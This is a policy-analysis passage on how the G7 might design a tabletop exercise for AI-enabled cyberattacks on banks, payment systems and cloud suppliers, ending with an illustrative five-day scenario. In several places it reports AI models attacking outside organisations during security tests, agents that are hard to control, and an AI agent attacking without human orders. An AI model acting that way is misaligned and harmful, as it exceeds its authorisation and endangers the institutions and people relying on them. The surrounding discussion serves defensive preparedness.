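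Real banks differ in size and can borrow from each other or sell assets, and a central bank could lend the missing 40 on the second day. Real payment systems also often queue payments until others arrive, which the example doesn't allow.

Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee measured the effect with real payments in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Using records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, they replayed each day as if one bank could receive payments but not send them. At first they assumed that every other bank made the same payments it had actually made that day. They then counted the banks whose reserves ended the day far below their usual level.

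When the attack hit one of the five most active US banks, it impaired an average of 38% of the rest of the network, weighted by bank size. The damage varied by day, so an attacker who knew the payments calendar could do more harm. The economists also found that attacks that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a large part of the system, which is a problem for supervisors who concentrate on the largest banks.

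In the bottom row of the table, banks hoard, and the payments they fail to make reach more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. Fedwire carries many times daily output on an ordinary day, most of it between financial firms, so this total is less extreme than it sounds. The 38% also needs careful reading, because an impaired bank in this study is one with unusually low reserves. It has not failed, and it might borrow what it needs by the evening. Still, the study gives organisers an estimate of how far the trouble would spread in one day if nobody intervened, which the IMF's warning does not.

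Something similar happened by accident in November 1985, when a software fault left the Bank of New York able to receive government securities, which it had to pay for, but unable to pass them on and collect the money. It had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In this case, the bank with the fault was the one that ran short of cash, because it was accumulating securities it could not deliver.

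When the whole payment system stops, payments are late but no bank's reserves drain into another's. A short outage of the whole system can therefore do less damage to liquidity than a long failure at one large bank that stops payments in only one direction. The IMF's June note cites technical failures of the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025 and the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 as evidence that operational trouble can spill into core markets.

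### Records that nobody can trust

An attack that alters a bank's records may do more harm than one that shuts down its computers. Suppose an attacker changes account balances for three weeks before anyone notices. The bank can either keep its current records, some of which are false, or restore a copy from before the attack and reconstruct three weeks of genuine payments.

Altering even a small share of a bank's balances can cast doubt on all of them. If an attacker altered one account in a thousand at a hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, 10,000 customers would have a false balance, and all ten million would have reason to wonder whether theirs was wrong. Other banks would have the same doubt about every payment instruction from it, so the safe choice would be to disconnect. Reconnection would then depend on someone vouching for the bank's records.

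US banks have an industry scheme for part of this, Sheltered Harbor, in which members store a protected copy of their customers' account data every night. The copies help a great deal if an attacker destroys data, but less if the attacker alters it slowly, because each night's copy includes the errors. Colliander reports that the Bank of England and commercial banks are preparing plans for deep recovery after an attack, and that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said on 15 October that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold.

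Evidence on this channel is thin, and no large bank is publicly known to have lost control of its main ledger in this way. The attacks on South Korean banks in 2026 exposed personal data, which hurts customers but doesn't stop a bank from knowing what it owes them. Experts take the danger of false records seriously, but players in an exercise about it would have few precedents to guide them.

### One supplier for many banks

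Banks that never trade with each other may still rent computing power from the same company. A critical third-party provider is an outside firm, such as a cloud or software company, whose failure would disrupt many financial institutions. An attack through such a firm can reach many banks at once without spreading from one to the next.

A shared supplier's failure is worse. If it stops two of the five invented banks from sending payments, each of the three healthy banks receives only 50 a day but still owes 100. Its reserves of 40 run out during the first day, so officials don't get the night they had to find out what was wrong when only one bank was affected.

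The IMF's June note distinguishes shared suppliers from shared technology. Banks that run the same flawed program on their own machines can each install a patch or switch the program off, but banks that depend on one company's service have to wait for that company or move to another, which can take months. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 involved both problems. It came from one supplier and disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but the computers stayed down for much longer, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

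AI makes such an event more likely, because an attacker who can find flaws quickly will gain the most from a flaw in something everybody uses. The best defence may be internal barriers that keep an intruder in one part of a network. They have to work quickly, because attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others, according to a CrowdStrike finding cited in the IMF's June note.

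Banks may still have good reason to use the big suppliers. A large cloud company can afford better security than a small bank, so spreading the business over many weaker suppliers might lead to more break-ins, each with smaller effects. But even if every bank chooses its supplier sensibly, the system can become dangerously dependent on a few, because no bank bears the losses its outage causes the others. IMF staff say that authorities often have an incomplete view of these dependencies, since few standard measures exist and supervision differs between countries. G7 officials could learn a lot before the exercise by trying to list which of their banks use the supplier in the scenario.

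### Depositors and lenders who leave

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once. Banks also borrow from other financial firms and large companies, often overnight, and those lenders can refuse to renew. If enough of them doubt a bank, it has to sell assets in a hurry, and the losses on those sales can leave a previously healthy bank insolvent.

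A cyberattack can delay a bank run, because many customers can't withdraw money while the bank's systems are down. The run may start when service returns, just as officials want to announce that the problem is over. It may also spread to other banks, because outsiders can't tell which of them share the flaw. The IMF's June note adds that attackers could use AI to flood the public with false reports during a crisis, which would make the authorities' statements harder to believe.

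The IMF's 2024 report found modest, fairly persistent deposit outflows at smaller US banks after cyberattacks, but no large run. Customers can move much faster than that, and in March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. But that bank had real losses and most of its deposits were uninsured, which gave its customers better reasons to leave than an outage would. *Cyber Runs* (2019), by Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger, examined twelve of the most important US financial institutions and found that they held enough liquid assets to survive a severe run by wholesale lenders.

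That finding is reassuring about large banks that can still use their assets. But a bank whose payment systems are down may own plenty of government bonds and be unable to sell them or deliver the cash. The technical failure and a loss of confidence could then make each other worse. Past runs test this part of the IMF's warning least well.

### Why the attacks of 2023 stayed small

On 31 January 2023, criminals using the LockBit ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) attacked ION, whose software many brokers used to process trades in futures and other derivatives. The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, some of which had to match and record trades by hand. For several weeks, the US derivatives regulator could not publish its weekly report on traders' positions on time. A US Treasury official said at the time that the attack did not pose a systemic risk, and that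 assessment proved right.

On 8 November that year, a ransomware attack disabled systems at the New York broker of ICBC, China's largest bank. The broker settled trades in US government bonds for its clients and financed them overnight. It disconnected its systems and, according to Bloomberg, sent settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. Reuters reported that the broker temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlement, and that ICBC put money into the broker to help repay the debt. Trading in US government bonds continued.

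Both attacks hit firms in the middle of important markets but had small effects, largely because substitutes were available. The exchanges and clearing houses that ION's clients used were still running, and people could do the software's job, though slowly. Clients of ICBC's broker could send trades through other brokers, and the broker's parent had enough money to cover the shortfall. Each attack also disabled only one company, apparently for ransom, and neither came during a market panic.

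This suggests that finance has more slack than the models assume. In Eisenbach and colleagues' baseline, banks keep paying a counterparty that has gone silent, whereas real banks would contact it. But most of the slack in 2023 came from firms that the attackers had left alone. If the same flaw had disabled the other brokers too, ICBC's clients would have had nowhere to send their trades, and nobody has enough staff to process a whole market by hand. Two attacks that ended well can't show how likely such a widespread failure is. The Record reported that Bailey has asked firms to prepare for this kind of case, in which several failures happen at once.

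### Four services compared

The service that fails determines which officials have work to do in the exercise. Retail payments are the card purchases, transfers and wages that households depend on. Large-value payments move money between banks. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a trade and collects collateral from both, so that one can be paid even if the other fails. Large-value payment systems and clearing houses are financial market infrastructures, shared systems through which institutions settle what they owe. Many banks also can't operate without cloud services, though these are not financial services themselves.

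| Service that fails | What the exercise would reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | Whether governments can explain the outage, keep cash available and get wages to people | Strains between countries, because much of this traffic is domestic |
| Large-value payments | How soon banks start hoarding, who may cut a bank off and who approves its reconnection | The public's reaction, at least on the first day |
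| Clearing | Whether a clearing house can collect collateral when trade records are missing, and which country's rules prevail | The concerns of ministers, few of whom know this business |
| Cloud services | Whether authorities know which banks depend on a supplier, and whether anyone can tell it whom to restore first | The financial decisions, if players spend the day waiting for the supplier's engineers |

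A retail payments failure would be the most vivid scenario, because everyone understands an empty cash machine and ministers would have to speak to the public within hours. But each government could handle much of the response alone, so the exercise would make little use of the other six.

Large-value payments suit a G7 exercise better. If a New York bank is disconnected, a French bank expecting dollars from it runs short, and the French authorities can't create dollars. People in the United States would decide whether to disconnect the bank, but the losses would fall in several countries. The organisers could also use the New York Fed's estimates to keep the scenario realistic.

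That choice would leave out the feature of AI-enabled attacks that worries the IMF most, unless a shared supplier causes the failure. The organisers could open with two banks in different countries that can receive payments but not send them. The players would learn only later that both banks use the same software. Officials would then have to decide whether to warn every other bank that uses it, knowing that the warning might start the hoarding.

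## Choosing the format and the participants

In a tabletop exercise, officials can discuss whether to warn every bank that uses a flawed program, but they can't find out whether the warning would reach the right engineer at each bank or how long a damaged payment system would take to restart. Other kinds of test can answer such questions but usually cost more. Katayama spoke of tabletop exercises after the Bangkok meeting, but the G7 could still combine them with other tests. It has not said whom it will invite.

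### The G7's exercises since 2019

The outlines of three joint G7 exercises are public. The first took place in June 2019, under an earlier French presidency. Reuters reported beforehand that France's central bank had organised it around malware in a technical component used by much of the financial sector. Twenty-four authorities were due to take part over three days, along with private firms from France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The G7 therefore has some experience with the shared weaknesses that worry the IMF, although in 2019 nobody expected an AI model to find them.

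The second exercise took place on 17 April 2024. According to the Banque de France, the exercise brought together 23 finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities, as well as private firms. The scenario was a large attack on financial market infrastructures and other financial firms in all seven countries. The authorities practised sharing information and coordinating their responses.

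The third ended on 18 May 2026, the day the ministers met in Paris. According to the Bank of Canada, its sessions tested improvements that came out of earlier simulations and workshops on incident response, recovery and crisis communication. It was therefore partly a retest, which suggests that there was a list of things to fix. The G7 has not published such a list, so outsiders can't tell which improvements worked.

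The Bank of Canada, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) and Japan's Financial Services Agency (*G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる 2026 年クロスボーダー協調演習実施*, 2026) each published a version of the announcement. The versions differ mainly in whom they quote, and none mentions AI in the scenario or private firms among the players.

Private firms probably did not take part. The 2026 text follows the 2024 text closely and lists the same four kinds of authority, but it omits the phrase about private industry. The attacker in the scenario probably did not use AI either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than six weeks before the exercise ended, which left little time to rewrite a scenario that authorities in seven countries had to agree on. If the attacker had used AI, the G7 would have had good reason to mention it, because its ministers were promising work on frontier AI that month.

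After the May exercise, the Cyber Expert Group adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently, but it has not published a calendar. Almost five years passed between the first two exercises and just over two between the next two. At the pace AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double about five times in two years, so attackers' capabilities would change greatly between exercises held that far apart.

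### Four ways to test readiness

A tabletop exercise is one of four common ways to test whether the financial system could cope with a cyberattack. In a live simulation, players carry out their procedures in real time, and technical staff may work on copies of real systems. In a supervisory cyber stress test, a regulator gives banks a scenario and asks for evidence of how they would respond and recover. In a threat-led penetration test, authorised testers imitate real attackers and attack a firm's live systems.

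| Format | What it tests | Main cost | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Decisions, contacts and legal powers | Senior people's time | Two authorities that each expect the other to act | Whether systems and staff can do what the players promise |
| Live simulation | Procedures carried out under time pressure | Staff at every participating firm, often for days | Unanswered calls, slow approvals and contradictory announcements | Whether the firms' real defences would have kept the attacker out |
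| Cyber stress test | Firms' plans and their evidence of recovery | Hundreds of hours of work at each bank | Which banks would recover too slowly | How people behave in a crisis |
| Threat-led penetration test | One firm's live defences | Weeks of skilled work, and some risk to real services | Real ways into the firm, and whether its staff notice | How other firms and the authorities would respond |

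### Tabletop exercises and live simulations

Quantum Dawn VIII is a well-documented example of a large tabletop exercise. SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms and investment banks, ran it from 4 to 6 November 2025. According to SIFMA (2026), it involved about 1,000 people from more than 100 financial firms, market infrastructures and public agencies.

In the scenario, a hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey and someone cut a transatlantic communications cable. Ransomware that exploited an unknown flaw then hit ACME Clearing, a fictitious clearing house. ACME disconnected itself to protect others, and DTCC, the real company at the centre of US securities settlement, cut its own links to ACME. A state claimed responsibility on social media for both cutting the cable and the ransomware attack.

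Nearly two-thirds of the participants said they were highly confident that their organisations could handle several crises at once. They expected more difficulty with the cable and the clearing house, because firms had not fully mapped their suppliers and had rarely tested together. Only 35% reported having the credentials that essential staff may need to reach a building during an emergency. SIFMA also concluded that firms should practise disconnecting from suppliers and reconnecting to them.

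These findings are useful because they identify problems that firms can fix. The confidence figure is less useful because the participants were judging themselves and had not had to restart anything.

Quantum Dawn VIII is also the closest well-documented precedent for an exercise with an AI-equipped attacker. SIFMA named AI as one of its themes, "as both adversary tradecraft and defender capability", and a panel discussed deepfakes and other threats that AI could make worse. But SIFMA attributed the simulated attack to a state, and its findings don't separate the effects of AI from those of the hurricane, the cable and the ransomware. The organisers of a G7 exercise therefore can't learn from it how much less time defenders would have against an AI-equipped attacker.

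Britain has made more use of live simulations through SIMEX, an exercise that the financial industry and the authorities run together every two years. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) describes a two-day simulation with 50 regulated firms and the country's financial authorities. The 2024 scenario was an infrastructure failure that forced the whole UK financial sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024). Both announcements came out in the week of the exercise, before there were any findings to publish.

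An earlier exercise, in 2018, is better documented. *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (Data Protection Report, 2019) describes a scenario in which one of the world's most important banks suffered a long outage, and says 29 firms and market infrastructures took part alongside the authorities. The Bank of England found that firms differed in how much risk they would tolerate before suspending a service, and that this could have "significant knock-on effects", according to Central Banking's *BoE finds room for improvement in cyber attack exercise*.

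That finding depended on having many firms in the same simulation. Each firm's policy may look sensible on its own, but problems begin when a cautious bank suspends payments that others still depend on, as in the earlier example of five banks.

Simulations can also include technicians. On the first day of Quantum Dawn IV in 2017, staff defended a simulated network, and on the second they practised crisis communication across the sector. In June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran Cyber Europe, a two-day exercise about attacks on ports and railways. More than 5,000 people took part, and the scenario required technical, operational and political levels to coordinate, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026).

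The G7 could borrow that division on a smaller scale. Specialists would play for a day or two and pass to ministers only the decisions they could not make themselves, so the ministers would need to join for perhaps an hour. The ministers would also receive information late and incomplete, as they would in a real crisis.

### Stress tests and attacks on live systems

In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, tested how 109 of them would respond to and recover from a cyberattack. The scenario assumed that all their preventive measures had failed and that the attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems, so the test did not assess the strength of their defences.

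According to the ECB (2024), every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 banks, about a quarter, also had to carry out an actual recovery of their IT systems and prove it had worked. Supervisors visited those 28 banks. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024), the ECB told banks to work on business continuity, backups and their scrutiny of outside suppliers.

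The ECB gave each bank its own feedback and used the results in its yearly supervisory review, but the results did not affect its guidance on how much capital banks should hold. It didn't name the banks, so the public learned little about which were slow to recover.

The test had 395 questions, and answering them took a typical bank hundreds of hours, according to KPMG's *Latest developments in cyber security* (2024). KPMG sells advice on such tests, so it has some interest in making them sound demanding. If the average was 300 hours, the 109 banks together spent 32,700 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work.

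A tabletop exercise for authorities alone would take far less staff time. If 23 authorities each sent ten people for an eight-hour day, it would take 1,840 hours, compared with 24,000 hours for a three-day exercise with 1,000 full-time participants. Neither figure includes the time needed to write the scenario. The difference comes largely from having fewer participants.

KPMG also found that some banks could not recover as fast as their own plans required. A tabletop exercise could easily miss this, because a player asked when a service will return will probably quote the plan.

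The Bank of England uses its stress tests to study how disruption affects the system as a whole. In 2022 it asked firms to model a fault that corrupted data in a retail payment scheme. The 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to each other and included workshops on how the firms would respond. Both tests led to practical decisions, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page.

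After the 2022 test, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its position on how much disruption to payments it would tolerate. It expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe scenario. But if restoring the service is impossible or would do more harm, firms may need another way to limit the damage, such as giving customers an overdraft so that they can still buy things. The 2024 test led the Financial Conduct Authority to confirm how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when firms put payments that matter for financial stability first, a question better settled in a workshop than during an attack.

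In April 2026, the Bank launched its next test, which covers the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and aligned it with that year's SIMEX. This should let the Bank compare what firms calculate with what they do in a simulation. The findings are due in the summer of 2027, which may be too late for the G7's scenario writers.

Of the four formats, only threat-led penetration tests involve someone actually trying to break in. In the UK's version, CBEST, an accredited company tries to get into a firm's live systems using methods based on current threats. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* page says the testers also assess whether they could disrupt important services and whether the firm detects and responds to them. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with the US focus on tabletop exercises.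 The British regulators reported in 2025 that firms still had gaps in their "foundational cyber defenses". A tabletop discussion is unlikely to expose such gaps, because the people describing the defences usually believe the defences work.

These tests take time. EU rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, on top of the preparation. Each test also covers only one firm, so a finance ministry can't learn from it whether its counterparts abroad would respond if contacted.

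If the testers used a frontier AI model, they would help show how such models perform against a well-defended bank, which is the largest gap in the evidence about the attacker. But several AI models attacked outside organisations during security tests in 2026, and a bank's live network connects to payment systems, suppliers and other banks. Testers would need strict limits on what the model could reach and a person ready to stop it at any moment. An isolated copy of the bank's systems would be safer but less realistic.

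A tabletop exercise is still the most sensible choice for the G7, because the G7 plans to test the procedures of public authorities. The other formats can supply facts for the exercise. Supervisors could give the organisers measured recovery times and successful routes of attack from their own tests beforehand, without naming the banks. If a player then announced that a bank would be working again by evening, the organisers could reply with how long a similar bank had taken to recover in a test.

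### Authorities alone or with the financial industry

The Japanese official left open whether private financial institutions would take part, and there are good reasons to leave them out. A supervisor can admit to other officials that it has no legal power to order a bank offline, or that nobody answers its emergency number at night, but it may be less frank in front of the banks it supervises. Intelligence agencies are also likely to share more about attackers and unrepaired flaws with a small group of officials.

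During an exercise, officials might have to discuss which banks would receive emergency money and which they would allow to close. A bank that heard the answer would know how much risk it could take at the public's expense.

Authorities run few of the systems that an attacker would hit, apart from the central banks' own payment systems, and a healthy bank's treasurer decides whether it keeps making payments. If a central banker plays the treasurer, the exercise tests only what central bankers believe about treasurers. The Bank of England would have had trouble discovering firms' differing attitudes to suspending services in its 2018 exercise if the firms had not taken part.

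Banks also have reason to be guarded. If a bank's representative admits during an exercise that its backups would take a week to restore, its supervisor may demand an explanation afterwards. A test that counts towards a bank's supervisory assessment, like the ECB's, gives the bank a strong incentive to prepare, but also an incentive to appear better prepared than it is. In the Bank of England's stress tests, firms take part voluntarily and decide for themselves what to fix. That approach suits the G7 better, since its exercise is meant to find faults in public procedures. The authorities could agree beforehand not to act against a bank over what it says during the exercise, unless it reveals an urgent danger to customers.

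Banks also compete with each other. One that learned of a rival's weakness could withdraw its deposits from that bank or try to win over its clients. Organisers can reduce this risk by making an invented firm the one in trouble, as SIFMA did with ACME Clearing, while real firms play themselves. They would still have to choose which banks to invite. They could invite a few large banks from each country, along with a trade association or shared service provider to represent small banks. The New York Fed's study found that serious trouble can also start at small banks.

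Market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses, have a stronger case for taking part than any single bank. There are fewer of them, and when one cuts off a member, banks in several countries may be affected within hours. They can also rehearse together on a large scale. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world simulated the default of the same imaginary member at the same time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). That exercise did not include a cyberattack, and clearing houses have detailed procedures for a member's default. They would be harder to coordinate in a crisis where nobody was sure whose records were correct.

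### Cloud companies and AI developers

On 20 October 2026, five days after the G7 meeting in Bangkok, a Google Cloud outage disrupted online services at several UK banks (Associated Press, *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks*, 2026). The technology adviser Neely explains that a power problem in one of Google's London zones caused the outage (*Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, 2026). At Revolut, a bank that customers use mainly through their phones, cards and the app were still not fully working at 5 p.m. Monzo, a competitor, had built a completely separate backup bank for this kind of event.

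The Google Cloud outage is a strong argument for including cloud companies, even though it wasn't caused by an attack. Without them, players would have to guess how soon a service could return and whether the provider could restore one customer before another. Since 13 July, the UK's financial regulators have directly overseen four global cloud providers, including Google Cloud. That gives British officials someone to contact, but it doesn't settle whether a provider would restore banks in London, Frankfurt or Tokyo first. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, warns that one provider's failure, or even a change in its policy, can affect firms in many countries.

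A cloud company might not want to discuss such priorities openly. It has customers outside finance, including hospitals and government departments, and a promise to put banks first would worry them. If it took part, it would also hear how banks planned to reduce their dependence on it. The Bank of England invites companies it doesn't regulate to join its stress tests as observers and advisers. The G7 could similarly invite a cloud provider to only the stage about restoring services, so that it wouldn't hear the governments' other discussions.

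AI developers know things that neither banks nor governments can easily find out. If an attacker uses a model through the developer's service, the developer may be able to see the activity and close the account. Developers also know what their next models can do before anyone else does. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set a precedent for inviting them in June 2024, when it held a tabletop exercise about a security incident involving an AI system, with players including OpenAI and Microsoft. The agency later published guidance on how AI companies and governments should share information about such incidents.

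On the day Katayama announced the exercises, Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic had called for binding rules on AI and faster cooperation with the financial sector over the following 12 months. The company's concerns included the speed of attacks, banks' reliance on the same suppliers and unequal access to defensive tools.

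Anthropic also sells access to models that banks use for defence. A frightening scenario could help its sales and a mild one could protect its reputation, so it's hard to predict how its advice would be biased. Competitors would object if only one or two developers got to know the officials who decide how banks may use AI. Access to models is already contentious. The ECB warned in November that even banks with strong security face risks from unequal access to advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

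The organisers would do better to base the attacker's abilities on evidence from public bodies such as AISI, which has no product to sell. AI developers could then play themselves. They might have to decide, for example, whether to suspend a model that attackers were misusing while hundreds of banks were relying on it to find flaws in their own systems. Developers would be least useful if the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, because there would be no account to close.

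### Countries outside the G7

In December 2021, Israel's finance ministry led a simulation called Collective Strength. Officials from ten countries took part: Austria, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IMF, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements also participated. Reuters reported that the scenario covered ten days, during which sensitive data appeared on the dark web, false news reports set off a run on banks, and attacks disrupted foreign exchange and bond markets. The participants discussed a coordinated bank holiday, extra time for borrowers to repay and emergency lending between central banks.

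The exercise shows that G7 members can rehearse a financial cyber crisis with other countries, including some outside their usual alliances. It also dealt with large economic decisions that cyber specialists could not make alone. But public accounts contain little information about whether any country changed its plans afterwards, so there is no good evidence that the wider membership led to better preparation.

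Some non-members are especially important to the G7's financial system. Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, has its headquarters in Belgium, and Switzerland is home to a globally important bank. Other countries are doing work that the G7 could use. Sweden's financial supervisor, for example, has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves against AI-driven attacks, Colliander reports. The ECB, which contributes to the G7's cyber work, supervises large banks in Belgium and the Netherlands. This gives the G7 a partial link to those countries, but the ECB can't speak for their finance ministries.

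Each new country adds people who need to be trusted with sensitive information, and the players may have to discuss which state they believe is behind the attack. The Financial Stability Board brings together many more countries, but its members include China and Russia, so a frank discussion would be difficult there. The G7 could run its own exercise first, then remove the secrets from the scenario and share it with other countries. Those countries could test the same decisions at home and compare their answers. That would do little to help a supervisor in Amsterdam who needed to join the G7's emergency call, so the organisers should at least test how the G7 would contact non-members.

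### What an AI exercise would add

The May exercise already covered a large attack in all seven countries, so size alone would add nothing to a new one. Replacing a criminal group with an AI agent would also add nothing if the rest of the exercise stayed the same, because the players would make the same decisions in the same order.

In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said it was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber test. It expected them to put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once and on problems that spread through shared technology. It also wanted to know whether existing arrangements would still work if AI left less time to detect, contain and recover from an attack.

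Of these, time is the easiest to add and would probably change the exercise most. Suppose it takes three hours to gather the G7's authorities on a call. In that time, an attacker who breaks into one new bank every 12 hours will probably have reached at most one more, while an attacker who needs 30 minutes for each bank could have reached six. Against the faster attacker, the authorities would have to decide in advance what each country may do by itself, because the attack would continue while they waited for agreement.

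An exercise about a flaw in shared technology would involve the private firms that were apparently missing in May. Officials can agree on the wording of a warning themselves, but they need a supplier to say whether it can repair the flaw and an infrastructure operator to say when it would reconnect a bank. One supplier and a few operators would be enough to expose the main problems, and they could leave before the discussion turned to secret intelligence or public money.

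The exercises may also need a different kind of attacker. The Bank of England's report from November pointed to more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models, and to recent incidents that showed how hard agents can be to control. That strengthens the case for including an attack that an AI agent launches without anyone ordering it. In such an attack, teams whose crisis plans start with working out who is attacking and why might lose hours on a question with no useful answer.

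The organisers can keep most of what they practised in May, including the contact lists and the procedures for agreeing on public statements. *When machines attack* found that financial authorities were generally strengthening their existing cyber rules instead of creating separate ones for AI, and the same approach makes sense for exercises. Under its long-term strategy, the Cyber Expert Group could also avoid the two-year wait by holding a short AI exercise between the larger ones and updating the attacker each time with the latest test results.

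## Working through a simulated attack

Even a short AI exercise takes months to prepare. The G7's non-binding guide, *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020), covers the process from choosing objectives to writing the final report. It predates frontier AI, but most of its advice still applies because the participants are human even when the simulated attacker is an AI system.

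### Objectives, injects and roles

The organisers start by setting objectives. The G7 recommends that these be clear, measurable, achievable and based on an assessment of real threats. "Improve coordination" is a poor objective because nobody could tell afterwards whether the players had met it. "Within an hour of the first alert, each country can list its large banks that use the affected software" is better, and also helps the organisers decide what to include in the scenario.

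The organisers then write the scenario and the injects, which are the developments announced to players during the exercise. The G7 suggests keeping some spare injects ready in case the players take the story in an unhelpful direction. Suppose the players react to the first sign of trouble by telling every bank to switch off the flawed program. That would end both the attack and the exercise by the second hour. It would be better to let the order work and then report that the shutdown has left two million people without their wages than to overrule it, because players who see a sensible decision overruled may stop taking the exercise seriously. The G7 advises organisers to decide beforehand how far they will let players depart from the plan.

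During the exercise, a facilitator leads the discussion while observers record what each team decides, when, and on what information. Observers should have no other job. A facilitator managing 20 officials can easily miss that two ministries expect different people to call the European Central Bank. A few more staff outside the room can play the banks, the press and the attacker.

Organisers who write a realistic scenario will probably find real gaps, such as a country with no night-time contact, and will want to fix them at once. The G7 suggests that they not do so, because fixing a gap quietly hides it from others who should know about it. They can instead report the gap to whoever is responsible or leave it for the players to discover. Leaving it makes sense for an out-of-date phone list if the exercise is a few weeks away, but much less for a security hole that a real attacker with a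 frontier model could find in an afternoon.

### An illustration: one flaw in three countries

This scenario is an illustration and does not come from the G7. Many banks use Causeway, an invented program that sends their instructions to payment systems. Its Canadian maker releases a patch on Sunday evening in Toronto, when it is already Monday morning in Tokyo. An attacker studies the patch to find the flaw it fixes, and breaks into the first bank about five hours after the release. That is fast but plausible, since Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first working Firefox exploit from a patch.

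Hour 1 is 3 p.m. on Monday in Tokyo, 7 a.m. in Frankfurt and 1 a.m. in New York.

| Time | What the players learn | Decision | Who can take it | What speaks for each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A Tokyo bank finds payment instructions that its staff did not write and traces them to Causeway | Alert other countries now or confirm the attack first | Japan's financial regulator and central bank | An early alert protects banks that the attacker has not reached. Waiting avoids a false alarm and a damaging leak |
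| Hour 4 | A Frankfurt bank can receive payments but not send them | Cut it off or stay connected | Each bank for its own links; the payment system's operator under its rules | Cutting it off protects other banks' records and reserves. Staying connected gets wages to its customers |
| Hour 6 | Forty other banks run Causeway without the patch, which its maker has barely tested on older versions | Patch at once or wait until night | Each bank | Patching closes the way in. Waiting avoids an outage during the payment day |
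| Hour 10 | A healthy German bank is €3 billion short, two hours before the payment system closes | Lend to it or let it look for money in the market | The central bank | A loan keeps payments moving. Other banks may be able to fill the gap without public help |
| Hour 12 | A New York bank has an intruder too, and a fake video shows the ECB's president closing all banks | Speak now or wait for more facts | Each authority and bank for itself | Silence lets the fake spread. A mistaken statement would weaken trust in later ones |
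| Day 2 | Investigators suspect an AI agent and trace some of its activity to a commercial model | Ask the developer for logs, a suspension of the account, or both | The developer, unless a court or regulator can compel it | Suspension may slow the attack. An open account lets investigators watch |
| Day 3 | The New York bank uses a restricted AI model to find hidden ways back into its systems. The other two banks have no access to the model | Extend access or share only the results | The developer and the US government | Access would speed up the search. Restriction keeps a powerful tool in fewer hands |
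| Day 4 | The Frankfurt bank can send urgent payments by hand, but some balances are false and its lenders want €6 billion back | Lend to it or prepare to close it | The central bank and the authority for failing banks | A loan could save a sound bank. If the bank is insolvent, some creditors escape at the public's expense |
| Day 5 | The Frankfurt bank declares its systems clean, but outside investigators have not finished | Reconnect on Friday or test over the weekend | Each bank for its own links, and the operator | Customers have waited all week. A second infection would be worse than two more days |

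Players can get through these five days in one if scenario time runs faster than real time, which also penalizes delay. For example, if ten minutes of discussion count as an hour on the first day, officials who spend half an hour on the first inject then learn that it is already hour 4 and that the Frankfurt bank has stopped making payments.

The Bank of England is preparing a similar exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to simultaneous cyber incidents. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank also plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test.

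### Whom to alert and what to tell them

At hour 1, the Japanese authorities know that one bank has an intruder and suspect that others are at risk. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) recommends that authorities and firms agree in advance on what triggers a joint response, but leaves the thresholds to them. If the rule in this scenario required victims in two countries, nobody outside Japan would hear about the attack until hour 4.

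A lower threshold means more false alarms. Suppose that a suspected attack at one large bank is enough to trigger a call, that each call occupies 50 officials for two hours, and that one alarm in ten is real. For every real attack, the nine false alarms would take up 900 working hours, or about half a year of one person's time. That is a small loss compared with a day without payments at a large bank. The more serious problem is that officials may be slow to respond to a real attack after nine false alarms.

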